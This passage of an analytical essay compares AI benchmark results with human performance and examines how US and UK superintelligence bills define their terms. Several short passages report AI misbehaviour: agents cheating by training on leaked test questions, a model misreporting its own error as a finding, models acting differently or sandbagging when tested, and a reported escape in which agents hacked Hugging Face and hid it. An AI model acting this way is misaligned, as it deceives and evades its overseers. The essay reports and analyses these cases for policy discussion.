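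ARC Prize now publishes both scores, using the standard harness to compare models under identical conditions and the adapted one to show how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. The adapted harness seems fairer on this point for comparing models with humans, since a person playing the game remembers why they made their last move.

### How ARC Prize set the human baseline

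*VISTA* (2026) reports that ARC Prize set the human baseline by testing 486 members of the public in 90-minute sessions. Ten first-time players tried each game, with a soft limit of 20 minutes per game and a hard limit of 30. ARC Prize included a game only if at least two of the ten completed every level. The baseline for each level is the upper-median number of actions among the people who completed it. If only two people completed a level, the baseline is the higher of their two counts.

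When the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says that "Humans can solve 100% of the environments", it therefore means that at least two of the ten testers finished each game, not that a typical person could finish all of them. Someone who gave up on a few games would score below 100%, so a system with a perfect score has probably outperformed most people in the study. But the test doesn't show how the system compares with people who are good at such games, because ARC Prize did not select testers for skill.

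GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort in the adapted harness, used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understood a game, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI even after AI could solve the games.

Counting actions ignores some differences between the conditions for models and humans. Reasoning steps and calls to other software do not count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time before each move, while the human testers had at most 30 minutes per game. In another experiment, GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own code. It wrote a maze solver for one game, then programs that modelled combat and moving guards. ARC Prize notes that its human testers had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad,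 so these results measure the model and its tools together.

People were much cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 per session, which works out to about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, roughly 19 to 27 times as much as one person, if it covered all 55 games in the set that ARC Prize uses for its own evaluations. ARC Prize also estimates that the energy a person's brain uses per game would cost 0.067 cents as electricity. The model's run cost about half a million times that, but the price of running a model also includes hardware and the provider's profit, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

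ARC Prize does not think GPT-6 Astra's score makes it AGI, and said before the result that a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most situations outside a test.

### Do test wins carry over to work?

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports both a perfect benchmark score and users' reports of failures. A system can get a perfect score and still fail in use. A company buying work from an AI system needs a finished product it can use, and several studies have tried to test whether AI systems can deliver one.

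OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. Experienced professionals supply tasks based on their work, such as writing a legal brief. Experts in the same occupation then compare a model's version with a human professional's, without knowing which is which. At launch, they rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of the comparisons, and preferred the professional's work in the rest.

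GDPval comes close to testing OpenAI's definition of AGI, which concerns economically valuable work. But the news site EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, and that this leaves open whether the model meets the definition. Even a high score would not settle the question, because GDPval's testers give the model a clearly described task, whereas a worker often has to find out what the client wants.

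The Remote Labor Index is a stricter test. It measures whether AI agents can complete whole freelance projects to an acceptable standard, using 240 real projects from 23 fields. In the original 2025 results, the best agent completed 2.5% of them and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. A reader's comment on *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives these figures and adds that 45.6% of the failures were work below professional standard, while another 35.7% were incomplete or unusable files. The agents of late 2026 are much stronger, so the 2.5% doesn't indicate what they can do. The results still show how much two measures of the same model can differ, since GPT-5 scored 57% on the ten mental abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues tested.

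Hong, Burnham and Bye tested models on tasks that staff at their employer, Epoch AI, do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded the results against the lists of requirements they would apply to an employee. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. On every task, the work would still have needed revision or been rejected if a person had submitted it.

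A model that averages 65% may still complete few tasks in full. If a task had ten requirements and the model had an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all ten only about 1% of the time. To meet all ten half of the time, it would need about a 93% chance on each. Real requirements are not independent, and some matter more than others, but the calculation shows why a model can do most of a job and still be unable to replace the person who does it.

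Some of the mistakes were also serious. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as a major finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch's graphic style. In general, the models did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement.

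The newer models that Hong tested in November 2026, including GPT-6.2 Astra, also fell short of the employee standard. Yet OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises "professional outputs that match industry standards". Hong's result and OpenAI's claim could both be true of different kinds of work, but the advertisement doesn't show that the model can do a whole job.

Epoch's method is biased in the other direction. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers keep removing the tasks that AI has mastered, the remaining ones will always make AI look inadequate. A fairer measure of the share of a job that AI can do would still count the mastered tasks.

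People who use the models for programming are more positive. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, tried GPT-6 Astra on practical tasks that used more than 20 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. It concluded that the model belonged to a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". This fits Epoch's finding that models do best at coding, but Latent Space chose its own tasks and did not compare the model with human engineers on them.

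### AI doing AI research

AI research is a useful case because its results are measurable and the leading companies already use AI for much of the work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 workdays of AI agent work for every eight hours of human labour. In June 2026, agents had contributed less effort than people. The heaviest tenth of users each use more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day at public prices, which would come to more than $1.75 million over 250 working days.

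These figures measure how much OpenAI relies on agents, but not whether the agents outperform researchers. An agent may spend a workday on an experiment that a good researcher would not have run. Tasks that are hard to automate may also take up a growing share of researchers' time and limit how much the research speeds up.

*ImportAI 449* (Clark) describes an early 2026 comparison of AI agents and human teams at improving existing language models through further training. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, raised the models' average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. Human teams had reached 51.1% with the same starting models, so the agent achieved about 36% of their improvement. Progress was fast, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached only 9.9% in September 2025. Today's models are considerably stronger than Opus 4.6.

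The comparison also shows how hard it is to equalise conditions. The human teams worked in their own laboratories, probably with more time and computing power than the agents had. A company deciding whether to replace a research team would want to know what the team and the agents could each do with the same budget. Someone worried about AI improving itself might care more about what thousands of agents could do with a company's entire supply of chips, a condition no human team could match.

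### Leaked questions and recognised tests

Some agents in that experiment also cheated by downloading the test questions and training the models on them, or by writing the questions into the training material. A high score obtained this way doesn't show that an agent can train a better model.

A model can also benefit from leaked material when nobody intends it to. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with its first two benchmarks. In testing, it gave Gemini 3 grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or saying which colour each number stood for. The model still used the correct colours in its reasoning, which strongly suggests that its training data contained many ARC puzzles.

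Keeping the test questions secret does not fully solve this problem. If the secret puzzles resemble the public ones, a developer can have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. The model may then do well on the test without being able to cope with anything new. To counter this, the Foundation makes the secret puzzles unlike the public ones.

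A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. It might be more careful than usual, which would make it look safer or more reliable than it is. Or it might do worse on purpose, and a company that wanted to stay below a legal threshold would have little reason to check for this.

### What a system can do at its best

Defenders of capability-based laws can reply that much of this evidence about ordinary performance is irrelevant. A law meant to prevent a disaster may need only evidence of what a system can do at its best. If a model can break into a power company's network, it matters little that it fails most of the time or makes poor charts.

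The reply is strong where an attacker can try repeatedly and can tell when an attempt has worked. Breaking into computers often meets both conditions, so the 83% in the programming example is a better guide to the danger than the 30%. The reply is weaker where one failure would alert the police, or where a plan has twenty steps and the attacker cannot test them separately. It doesn't work for a law about replacing workers or approving medical devices, because such a law has to consider how a system usually performs.

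In best-case testing, one success proves that a system can do something, but a failure may only mean that the testers used the wrong harness. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games in July 2026. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, raised the score to 95.35% without changing the model. Their harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens and use it to plan. They also reran the model with more reasoning on games where it scored below 80, and kept the better result. A regulator who had relied on the first score would have badly underestimated the model.

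A law can't simply require testers to find a system's best possible performance, because they could always try another harness or spend more money. Even a system with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 independent attempts. The drafter therefore has to set a limit, for example by covering any system that can complete a specified cyberattack at least once in 100 attempts, using publicly available tools and a total budget of $10,000. A system with a 3% chance per attempt would have about a 95% chance of meeting that test, but would do worse than almost any competent human hacker if each had only one try.

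## Laws that compare AI with human performance

Drafters in the US Congress have so far compared AI with humans much more loosely than a limit of 100 attempts and $10,000 would. Two bills define superintelligence partly by whether a system matches or beats people at mental work. Their definitions are worded similarly but serve very different purposes, since one would determine what officials study and the other would help determine who could go to prison. Neither bill is law, and both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends in January 2027.

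### The Hawley and Blumenthal bill requires three traits

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, numbered S. 2938, in September 2025. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has all of these traits, or that someone could easily modify to have them:

- Autonomy: the AI can make software work effectively on its own "for long stretches of time in open-ended environments", in pursuit of broad objectives.
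- Human-level performance: it can make software "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks", including decision-making, learning and adapting.
- Self-modification: it can make software "potentially exhibit the capacity" to change or improve itself in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight", which poses substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity.

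The human comparison leaves most of the template for "outperforms humans" blank. It doesn't specify which humans, and the margin is zero because matching them is enough. "Most" means more than half at minimum, but the share depends on whether domains or tasks are counted. Suppose mental work has ten domains containing 100 tasks in all, and three large domains account for 60 of the tasks. An AI that matches people on every task in those three domains and none elsewhere matches them on 60% of tasks but in only 30% of domains. It would probably qualify under "most domains or tasks", because the "or" lets either count suffice.

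The bill's opening statement is stricter than its definition. It refers to AI advancing toward human-level capabilities in "virtually all domains", which is much closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence. A system that meets the definition's human comparison might only be a Competent AGI on DeepMind's scale.

The autonomy trait is also open to interpretation because the bill does not specify how reliable a system must be to work "effectively". A model's time horizon shrinks sharply as the required reliability rises. The words "potentially" and "could plausibly" make the self-modification trait much less demanding than it looks. A coding agent that can edit the software around its own model arguably has the potential to get around human control. Whether such an agent qualifies then depends largely on whether the closing words about unprecedented risks add a further condition or only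 explain why self-modification matters.

Requiring all three traits still narrows the definition. An AI that answered every question better than any expert, but could not pursue a goal on its own, would not be superintelligent under S. 2938.

### The 2025 definition doesn't decide who has duties

S. 2938 would regulate developers of "advanced" AI systems, which it defines by the amount of computing power used in training. They would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights (a model's trained parameters) on request. A developer that refused could not release its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

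None of these duties depends on whether a system is superintelligent. If Congress deleted the definition of superintelligence, the same companies would have the same duties. The testing requirement would cover a useless model trained above the compute threshold but not a superintelligent system trained below it.

Outside its definition, the term appears only in instructions to the testing programme. The programme would help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence. Within 360 days of the law taking effect, it would also produce a plan for permanent oversight, which would assess how close the tested systems were to superintelligence. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the programme would also propose ways to prevent or manage it, including nationalisation.

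A loose definition does limited harm in this role because officials asked whether systems are approaching superintelligence do not need to answer yes or no. They could report that a model matches average adults on 80% of tasks and skilled workers on 40%, and let Congress decide what those results mean. If they misjudged a system, later testing could correct their report, since the bill requires the programme to update its plan every year. The risk is that Congress will copy the definition, without making it more precise, into a later law that restricts what companies can build.

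### In the 2026 ban, the human comparison is enough

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, put a similar comparison at the centre of a prohibition. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, before releasing its full text, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted. A one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gave two alternative definitions of superintelligence:

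- An AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so.
- An AI system capable enough to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing the US government or "undermining" it.

The summary leaves two of the 2025 bill's traits, autonomy and self-modification, out of the human comparison. It also replaces "most" with "a broad range", which is easier to meet. An AI that matches people on 30 of 100 tasks, spread across law, medicine, programming and a dozen other fields, covers a broad range of the tasks but not most of them.

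The sponsors seem to have raised that threshold before introducing the bill on 23 September. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the introduced text covers a system that beats human cognitive performance "in most domains or tasks", which brings back the word "most" from the 2025 bill.

It is less clear whether a system must beat people or only match them. On the day of the announcement, the sponsors' summary used "match or exceed", while their press release, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, used "surpass human intelligence". Descriptions of the introduced bill also use the stricter wording: Stan uses "beats", and both the Associated Press story in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’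 ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) use "exceeds". But journalists often shorten legal wording, so these descriptions don't prove that "match" was dropped from the bill. The difference matters most where AI and people perform at similar levels. If bots and professional forecasters were equally good, for example, forecasting would count toward "match or exceed" but not toward "exceed".

The disempowerment definition does not mention human performance. It could include a system that is poor at most human jobs but extremely good at the few skills needed to seize power, which a comparison with humans could miss. However, "undermining" a government is much easier than disempowering humanity, and a successful disinformation campaign might be enough. Testers also cannot directly check whether a system could do either, so they would have to infer it from narrower tests.

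The bill would also ban some systems that are not superintelligent under either definition. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as any that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six it lists include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and one that concerns bypassing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call also reports the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

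The 2025 bill lists self-modification as one of three traits that a system must have to count as superintelligent. Under the 2026 bill, self-modification alone could make a system illegal.

According to the sponsors' summary, individuals would face up to 20 years in prison and organisations a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means dissolving a company or taking away its right to do business. Sanders and Casar compare these penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Their new federal department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

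### A much higher bar in the Statement on Superintelligence

In March 2026, an earlier draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026), which would have stopped construction of new AI data centres, quoted a demand by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and others for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The Statement on Superintelligence, the October 2025 open letter that made this demand, describes superintelligence very differently, as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

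The difference is easier to see with the test from the earlier example, on which adults average 50, skilled workers average 70, and the best of 1,000 skilled workers scores 102.

| Text | Which humans? | Share of tasks | Margin | Score needed on the imaginary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Not specified | "Most domains or tasks" | None | 50, 70 or 102, depending on the humans |
| Summary of the 2026 ban | Not specified | "A broad range" | None | 50, 70 or 102, depending on the humans |
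| 2026 ban as journalists describe it | Not specified | "Most domains or tasks" | Any lead | Just above 50, 70 or 102 |
| Statement on Superintelligence | All humans | Essentially all | "Significantly" | About 112, if the lead must be one standard deviation |

An AI that scored 75 on nearly every such test would beat both the average adult and the median skilled worker. A prosecutor or official could reasonably call its performance superintelligent under either bill's wording, but it would not qualify under the Statement, because many people would still score higher.

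The Statement also asks for a ban that could end once there is both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably. The 2026 bill's ban is permanent, so lifting it would take another act of Congress. People who signed the Statement could therefore oppose the bill without contradicting themselves.

An open letter can use loose words such as "essentially all" because its signatories need to agree only on the general aim. Even so, the Statement's definition would be easier to apply to most systems than either bill's, since if many people still beat an AI by a wide margin at even one task, that is good evidence that the AI doesn't yet meet the definition. But the definition would take effect very late, and a system could be dangerous long before it significantly outperformed every human at essentially everything.

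### What "can easily be modified to exhibit" adds

Both S. 2938 and the summary by Sanders and Casar include AI that lacks the listed abilities but that someone could "easily" modify to have them. Otherwise, a company could avoid the definition by switching off a system's memory during testing, or by requiring a person to approve each action, and then removing the restriction afterward.

It also covers abilities that appear only with a better harness, like the one that raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games.

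"Easily" is hard to define because it might refer to money, time or expertise. A change that is easy for a leading laboratory may also be impossible for an ordinary user. Building that harness took skilled researchers, but once somebody publishes a harness, anyone who can run the software can use it, so a hard modification can suddenly become easy.

This could change a model's legal status without its developer doing anything. Suppose a company lawfully releases a model that matches people on 45% of tasks, and six months later someone else publishes a free harness that raises the figure to 55%. If "most" means more than half, the company and every customer who downloaded the model now possess a system that someone could easily turn into a superintelligence. Officials would note the development in their next report under the 2025 bill, while continuing to deploy the model could be a crime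 under the ban.

A drafter could limit the problem by defining an easy modification as, for instance, one that costs less than $10,000 and uses only tools that were publicly available when the developer released the model. The second condition would protect developers if new tools were invented later, but it would also leave some dangerous models outside the law. It might be better to give developers a fixed period to withdraw or secure a model after a new tool makes it easy to modify.

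### Applying the definitions to four systems

Neither human comparison specifies which humans or test conditions to use, so each system needs to be assessed under at least two readings. An easy reading compares the AI with average adults on short, clearly described tasks, and success on "a broad range" of them is enough. A strict reading compares it with skilled workers on whole projects, and it must match them in most kinds of mental work.

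| System | Superintelligent under S. 2938? | Under the 2026 human comparison, easy reading | Under the 2026 human comparison, strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading general-purpose model of late 2026 | Only if all three traits get an easy reading | Yes | Probably not |
| Program that can only play Go | No | No | No |
| Small model distilled from a large one | Less likely than the large model | Yes, if it keeps enough of the large model's ability | No |
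| Large team of agents | The most likely of the four | Yes, if the team counts as one system | Possibly |

The general-purpose model shows how much a court would have to decide for itself. It writes, calculates and programs better than most adults, so it easily passes that comparison. But in Hong's tests of November 2026, neither of the two leading models met Epoch AI's standard for employees. The tests used one organisation's work, so they do not show how the models would perform across the economy, but they are a good reason to doubt that the models would qualify under the strict reading.

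Both bills leave out the Go program, because one game is neither a broad range nor most tasks.

The two bills differ most clearly in how they would treat the distilled model. Under S. 2938, its maker might have no duties, because distillation can take far less computing power than the threshold. The ban would apply to possession as well as development, so a student with a copy of the model on a laptop could be breaking the law if the model counted as superintelligent or had one of the precursor characteristics. Many language models can deceive people when told to, so the deception characteristic in particular would need careful limits.

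The sponsors had teams of agents most clearly in mind. Axios reported that in July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers for their assignment. The agents acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their instructions, and tried to hide it. According to the sponsors' press release, the agents sent each other tens of thousands of messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

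This episode is strong evidence for testing teams as well as single models, but the legal definitions don't fit teams well. S. 2938 defines an "AI system" as "a particular model, program, or tool", which does not obviously include a thousand cooperating programs. The bill's definition of superintelligence avoids this problem because it refers to "artificial intelligence", which the bill defines as a technology rather than a single product. The summary of the 2026 ban uses "system" in both of its definitions, so a defence lawyer could argue that each agent was a separate system and that none of them could match people across most tasks, let alone disempower humanity.

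### Would the ban cover AI that already exists?

On the easy reading, the human comparison already covers the leading models. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reaches a similar conclusion from the bill's list of precursor characteristics. The sponsors' press release introducing the bill said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the list, so Reason argues that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw the systems leading companies develop today.

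A press release does not determine what a statute means, and "automate" could mean automating the whole process of AI research. OpenAI's agents now do much of its research, but people still choose many of the projects and check the results. The sponsors would find it harder to explain away the other half of the phrase, "greatly accelerate". Reason cites a November 2026 estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. If AI use caused more than half of the increase, progress was at least a third faster than it would have been without that extra help. People could disagree about whether a third counts as "greatly", but a doubling probably would.

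Casar's closest public reply to Reason was to tell reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. Roll Call reports that he also expressed excitement about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs. But Reason's charge concerns the most advanced systems, and the bill could make every leading chatbot illegal while leaving a cancer-detection program legal.

The bill's structure gives the sponsors a better defence. Besides the permanent ban, the bill would pause work on advanced AI until the new department had rules in place. Developers could then seek approval to deploy their systems. If the ban already covered every leading model, there would be little left to pause or approve. Courts usually avoid interpretations that make part of a law pointless, so a judge might read the ban as applying only to systems well beyond today's. The department's power to supervise the removal of dangerous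 capabilities also suggests that the sponsors expected some systems to be made safe, not destroyed.

One could also reply that the ban should cover some existing systems. In announcing the bill, Casar described current models as "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled" and urged Congress to ban such systems immediately. After the July breach, that is a serious position, but it concerns control. Comparing an AI with human performance does not measure control, because an AI could match people at most tasks and stay reliably under control, or be much weaker and still escape.

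Supporters of the ban at AI companies have defended its aim more than its wording. In statements that Fortune published, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI's safety staff wrote that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, called existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Their comments don't help a developer work out whether a particular model is legal.

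The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports an AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, but he opposes the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) responded to the version announced on 3 September. He called a permanent ban by one country too broad and likely to leave the United States behind, and he thought the proposal was naive about how hard AI is to benchmark. He also worried that authoritarians could exploit the rules. The benchmarking objection is his strongest, and restoring "most" does not answer it, because a change in the tasks, the humans or the harness can still reverse the result of a comparison.

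Marcus prefers Anthony Aguirre's wording, which would let developers continue with narrow tools and with systems significantly below the current frontier. Developers could build systems with a greater combination of intelligence, generality and autonomy only after showing an independent authority, with high assurance, that they could control those systems. This wording avoids the comparison with humans. "Significantly below" is still vague, but a developer who was unsure could ask the authority before building anything.

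In November 2026, Casar suggested a narrower alternative. He said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, would be a priority in the new Congress. The new bill would need to define the term, because Reason found that the existing bill uses it only once, without defining it.

### Why vagueness matters more in a criminal law

A developer regulated under S. 2938 can estimate before training whether its next system will cross the compute threshold, and so whether it must join the testing programme. Under the ban, a researcher would instead need to know whether the system will be superintelligent, and could be imprisoned for guessing wrong.

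The US Constitution's guarantee of due process requires criminal laws to be clear enough to give ordinary people fair notice of what they forbid, and to keep police and prosecutors from enforcing them as they like. Courts tolerate more vagueness in civil laws, especially those that regulate business. The Supreme Court explained in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) that mistakes have less severe consequences in civil cases, and that businesses can be expected to study the rules and may be able to ask an agency what they mean.

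A criminal law can use vague words and still be valid. Juries regularly decide whether somebody drove dangerously or took an unreasonable risk, but they judge what the person actually did. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that depended on whether an earlier crime involved "a serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine a typical version of the crime, estimate how risky it was, and decide how much risk was enough, with little guidance for any step.

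The ban on precursor characteristics looks vulnerable to the same objection. To decide whether an unlisted ability "could lead to" superintelligence, a court would have to imagine how the technology might develop, estimate the chance that the ability would contribute, and decide how large a chance was enough. The six listed characteristics would be easier to defend, because testers can at least look for them in an actual system.

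The human comparison is somewhere in between, because testers can measure a real system's performance, but the result depends on choices that the definition leaves open. Suppose prosecutors show that a model beats average adults on 70 of 100 tasks, and the defence shows that it loses to skilled workers on 60 of the same 100. Both results could be accurate, so the jury would mostly be deciding what the law means.

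Laws can reduce this problem by punishing only people who know they are breaking them, but the ban's criminal penalties also apply to reckless violations, as Reason points out. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A vague definition makes this standard much harsher. A developer who has read the arguments over whether current models are AGI knows there is a real chance that a court would find its model superintelligent, because nobody agrees on the test, so the uncertainty in the law could itself become evidence that the developer was reckless.

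Vagueness could also help guilty developers. Prosecutors must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and a company that can afford expert witnesses could easily find some who sincerely believe its model falls short of human performance. In early 2026, well-informed people examined the same Claude model and disagreed about whether it met OpenAI's definition of AGI. A jury that heard such a disagreement might well acquit. Cautious developers would probably stop far below the intended limit, while those most willing to risk prosecution would exceed it.

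The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak for the same reason. In a prosecution over a bomb or enriched uranium, the defence will rarely dispute what the object is. To make the ban as clear, its drafters would need to name the tasks, the human group, the margin and the test conditions, or let developers get a binding answer on whether the ban applies before they begin training.

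## Laws that define AI by the harm it could do

A drafter who doesn't want to specify the tasks, the human group and the margin can leave human performance out of the definition. The law then covers any system that could cause a particular kind of harm, such as shutting down the power grid, or that could escape its operators' control. The disempowerment definition in the Sanders and Casar bill works this way, but the bill also includes a comparison with humans. A British bill uses only this approach.

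In the template for "outperforms humans", this removes the humans $H$, the share $q$ and the margin $m$, and replaces the tasks $T$ with a harm $X$. The system $S$ and the conditions $C$ remain. The drafter also has to decide how likely the harm must be, so a system qualifies if

$$P(S \text{ causes } X \text{ under conditions } C) \geq p$$

If $p$ is 50%, the law covers only systems that would probably succeed. If $p$ is 1%, it also covers systems that would fail 99 times in 100. The lower threshold may be sensible when $X$ is the fall of a government.

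### How the UK bill defines superintelligence

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, wrote it with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to back the bill. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government declined and did not think the bill was the "right approach", but was exploring narrower measures against national security risks.

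Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law. The wording still matters outside Britain, because ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

Section 3 of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a complete draft from May 2026, defines an AI system as superintelligent if it can cause serious damage to the UK's security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition that Out-Law quotes from the introduced bill is almost identical, although Sobel may have changed other parts of the draft before September.

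The definition covers only AI that could seriously damage national security by getting around a human authority. A chatbot that helps a burglar avoid the police doesn't qualify, because it gets around an authority without seriously damaging national security. Faulty software in a million cars doesn't qualify either, because although it might do serious damage, it wouldn't do so by getting around an authority.

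The verbs describe acts of very different difficulty. Neutralising the army is far beyond any system known today, but a program that stole defence secrets without being traced would have circumvented the intelligence services, and the theft could seriously damage national security. Human spies have done the same, so it doesn't require superintelligence.

Section 3 also does not require the traits that Sobel finds most alarming. He told Parliament that superintelligent AI would be able to improve itself, replicate itself and resist attempts to shut it down. In *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, published in The House, he calls it "a threat actor in its own right". Without these requirements, a hacking tool that acts only on a hostile government's orders could qualify. Including such a tool is defensible because the damage would be the same, but "superintelligence" is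 then a misleading name for what the bill covers.

Section 3 uses the word "can" without specifying $p$ or $C$. It does not state how likely the system must be to succeed, how many attempts it may have, or whether a skilled person may help it.

### Resources, skills and accelerants

Sections 4 to 6 add three kinds of "precursor" to superintelligence. Each must appear in regulations made by a government minister, but the draft requires the minister to list certain ones.

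- Precursor resources are measurable inputs that are essential to a process that contributes to superintelligence. The minister must list computing power. The draft sets no limit on its use, but the main suppliers would have to record who uses it and, if they know, for what purpose.
- Precursor skills are abilities whose improvement suggests that a system is getting closer to superintelligence. The minister must list four: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into seriously harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A system has one of these skills only if it can use it "independently", without meaningful human direction.
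- Precursor accelerants are research goals that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. The minister must list automated AI research, in which AI systems do a substantial part of the research with "material autonomy".

Skills and accelerants both refer back to superintelligence, so the definition of that term still has some influence on which ones a minister could add. It has little influence on the five that the draft itself names. A defendant could hardly argue that hacking isn't a sign of approaching superintelligence once Parliament had told the minister to list it.

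### How a precursor becomes a crime

Section 7 makes it an offence to intentionally do something designed to develop superintelligence or to "facilitate" its development. Standing alone, this would require prosecutors to prove what somebody was ultimately trying to build. But the section then says that facilitating includes any activity designed to produce a material improvement in a precursor skill, and any activity that counts as an accelerant. A prosecution could therefore go like this:

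1. A company in Leeds sets out to make its model much better at breaking into computers.
2. Breaking into computers is a listed skill, and the improvement the company wants is material.
3. Section 7 treats the project as an activity designed to facilitate superintelligence.
4. The people responsible face up to life in prison, even if the training fails and nobody at the company ever wanted a superintelligence.

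The draft specifically rules out defending the work on the grounds that it was meant to bring benefits, followed a voluntary safety code, or was a sideline to other research.

Section 7 also covers recklessness. Suppose the company wanted only a better programming assistant, but the model's hacking improved along with its programming. Under section 8, a court would presume a substantial risk of developing or facilitating superintelligence, because the work had materially improved a listed skill. Prosecutors would still have to show that the company gave the risk too little thought, or went ahead when a reasonable developer with the same knowledge would not have. Ignoring the precautions that ministers prescribe under section 13, such as filtering hacking material out of the training data, would normally be enough to prove recklessness.

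Section 14 is simpler. It makes intentional work on an accelerant a crime in itself, with the same penalties.

| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | Must a superintelligence exist? | Maximum penalty for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 7, intent | Work designed to build superintelligence, materially improve a listed skill or automate AI research | No | Life in prison |
| Section 7, recklessness | Reckless disregard of a substantial risk, which the court presumes after a material improvement in a listed skill | No | Life in prison |
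| Section 9 | Intentionally deploying or operating a superintelligence | Yes | Life in prison |
| Section 13 | Failing to take the prescribed precautions without a reasonable excuse | No | A fine |
| Section 14 | Intentionally working on automated AI research | No | Life in prison |

Only the section 9 offence requires a system that meets the headline definition. A jury could convict on the other offences without hearing evidence about whether an AI could defeat the police. The precursors therefore determine most of what the bill covers in practice.

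Much therefore depends on the meaning of "material". Section 13 defines a material improvement, for that section only, as one that an expert would consider a meaningful increase in the system's ability. Sections 7 and 8, which can lead to a life sentence, use the word without defining it. A court would probably apply section 13's definition to them. Even then, the definition sets no minimum level of skill, so turning a very poor hacking program into a mediocre one could count.

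### Present research that the offences would reach

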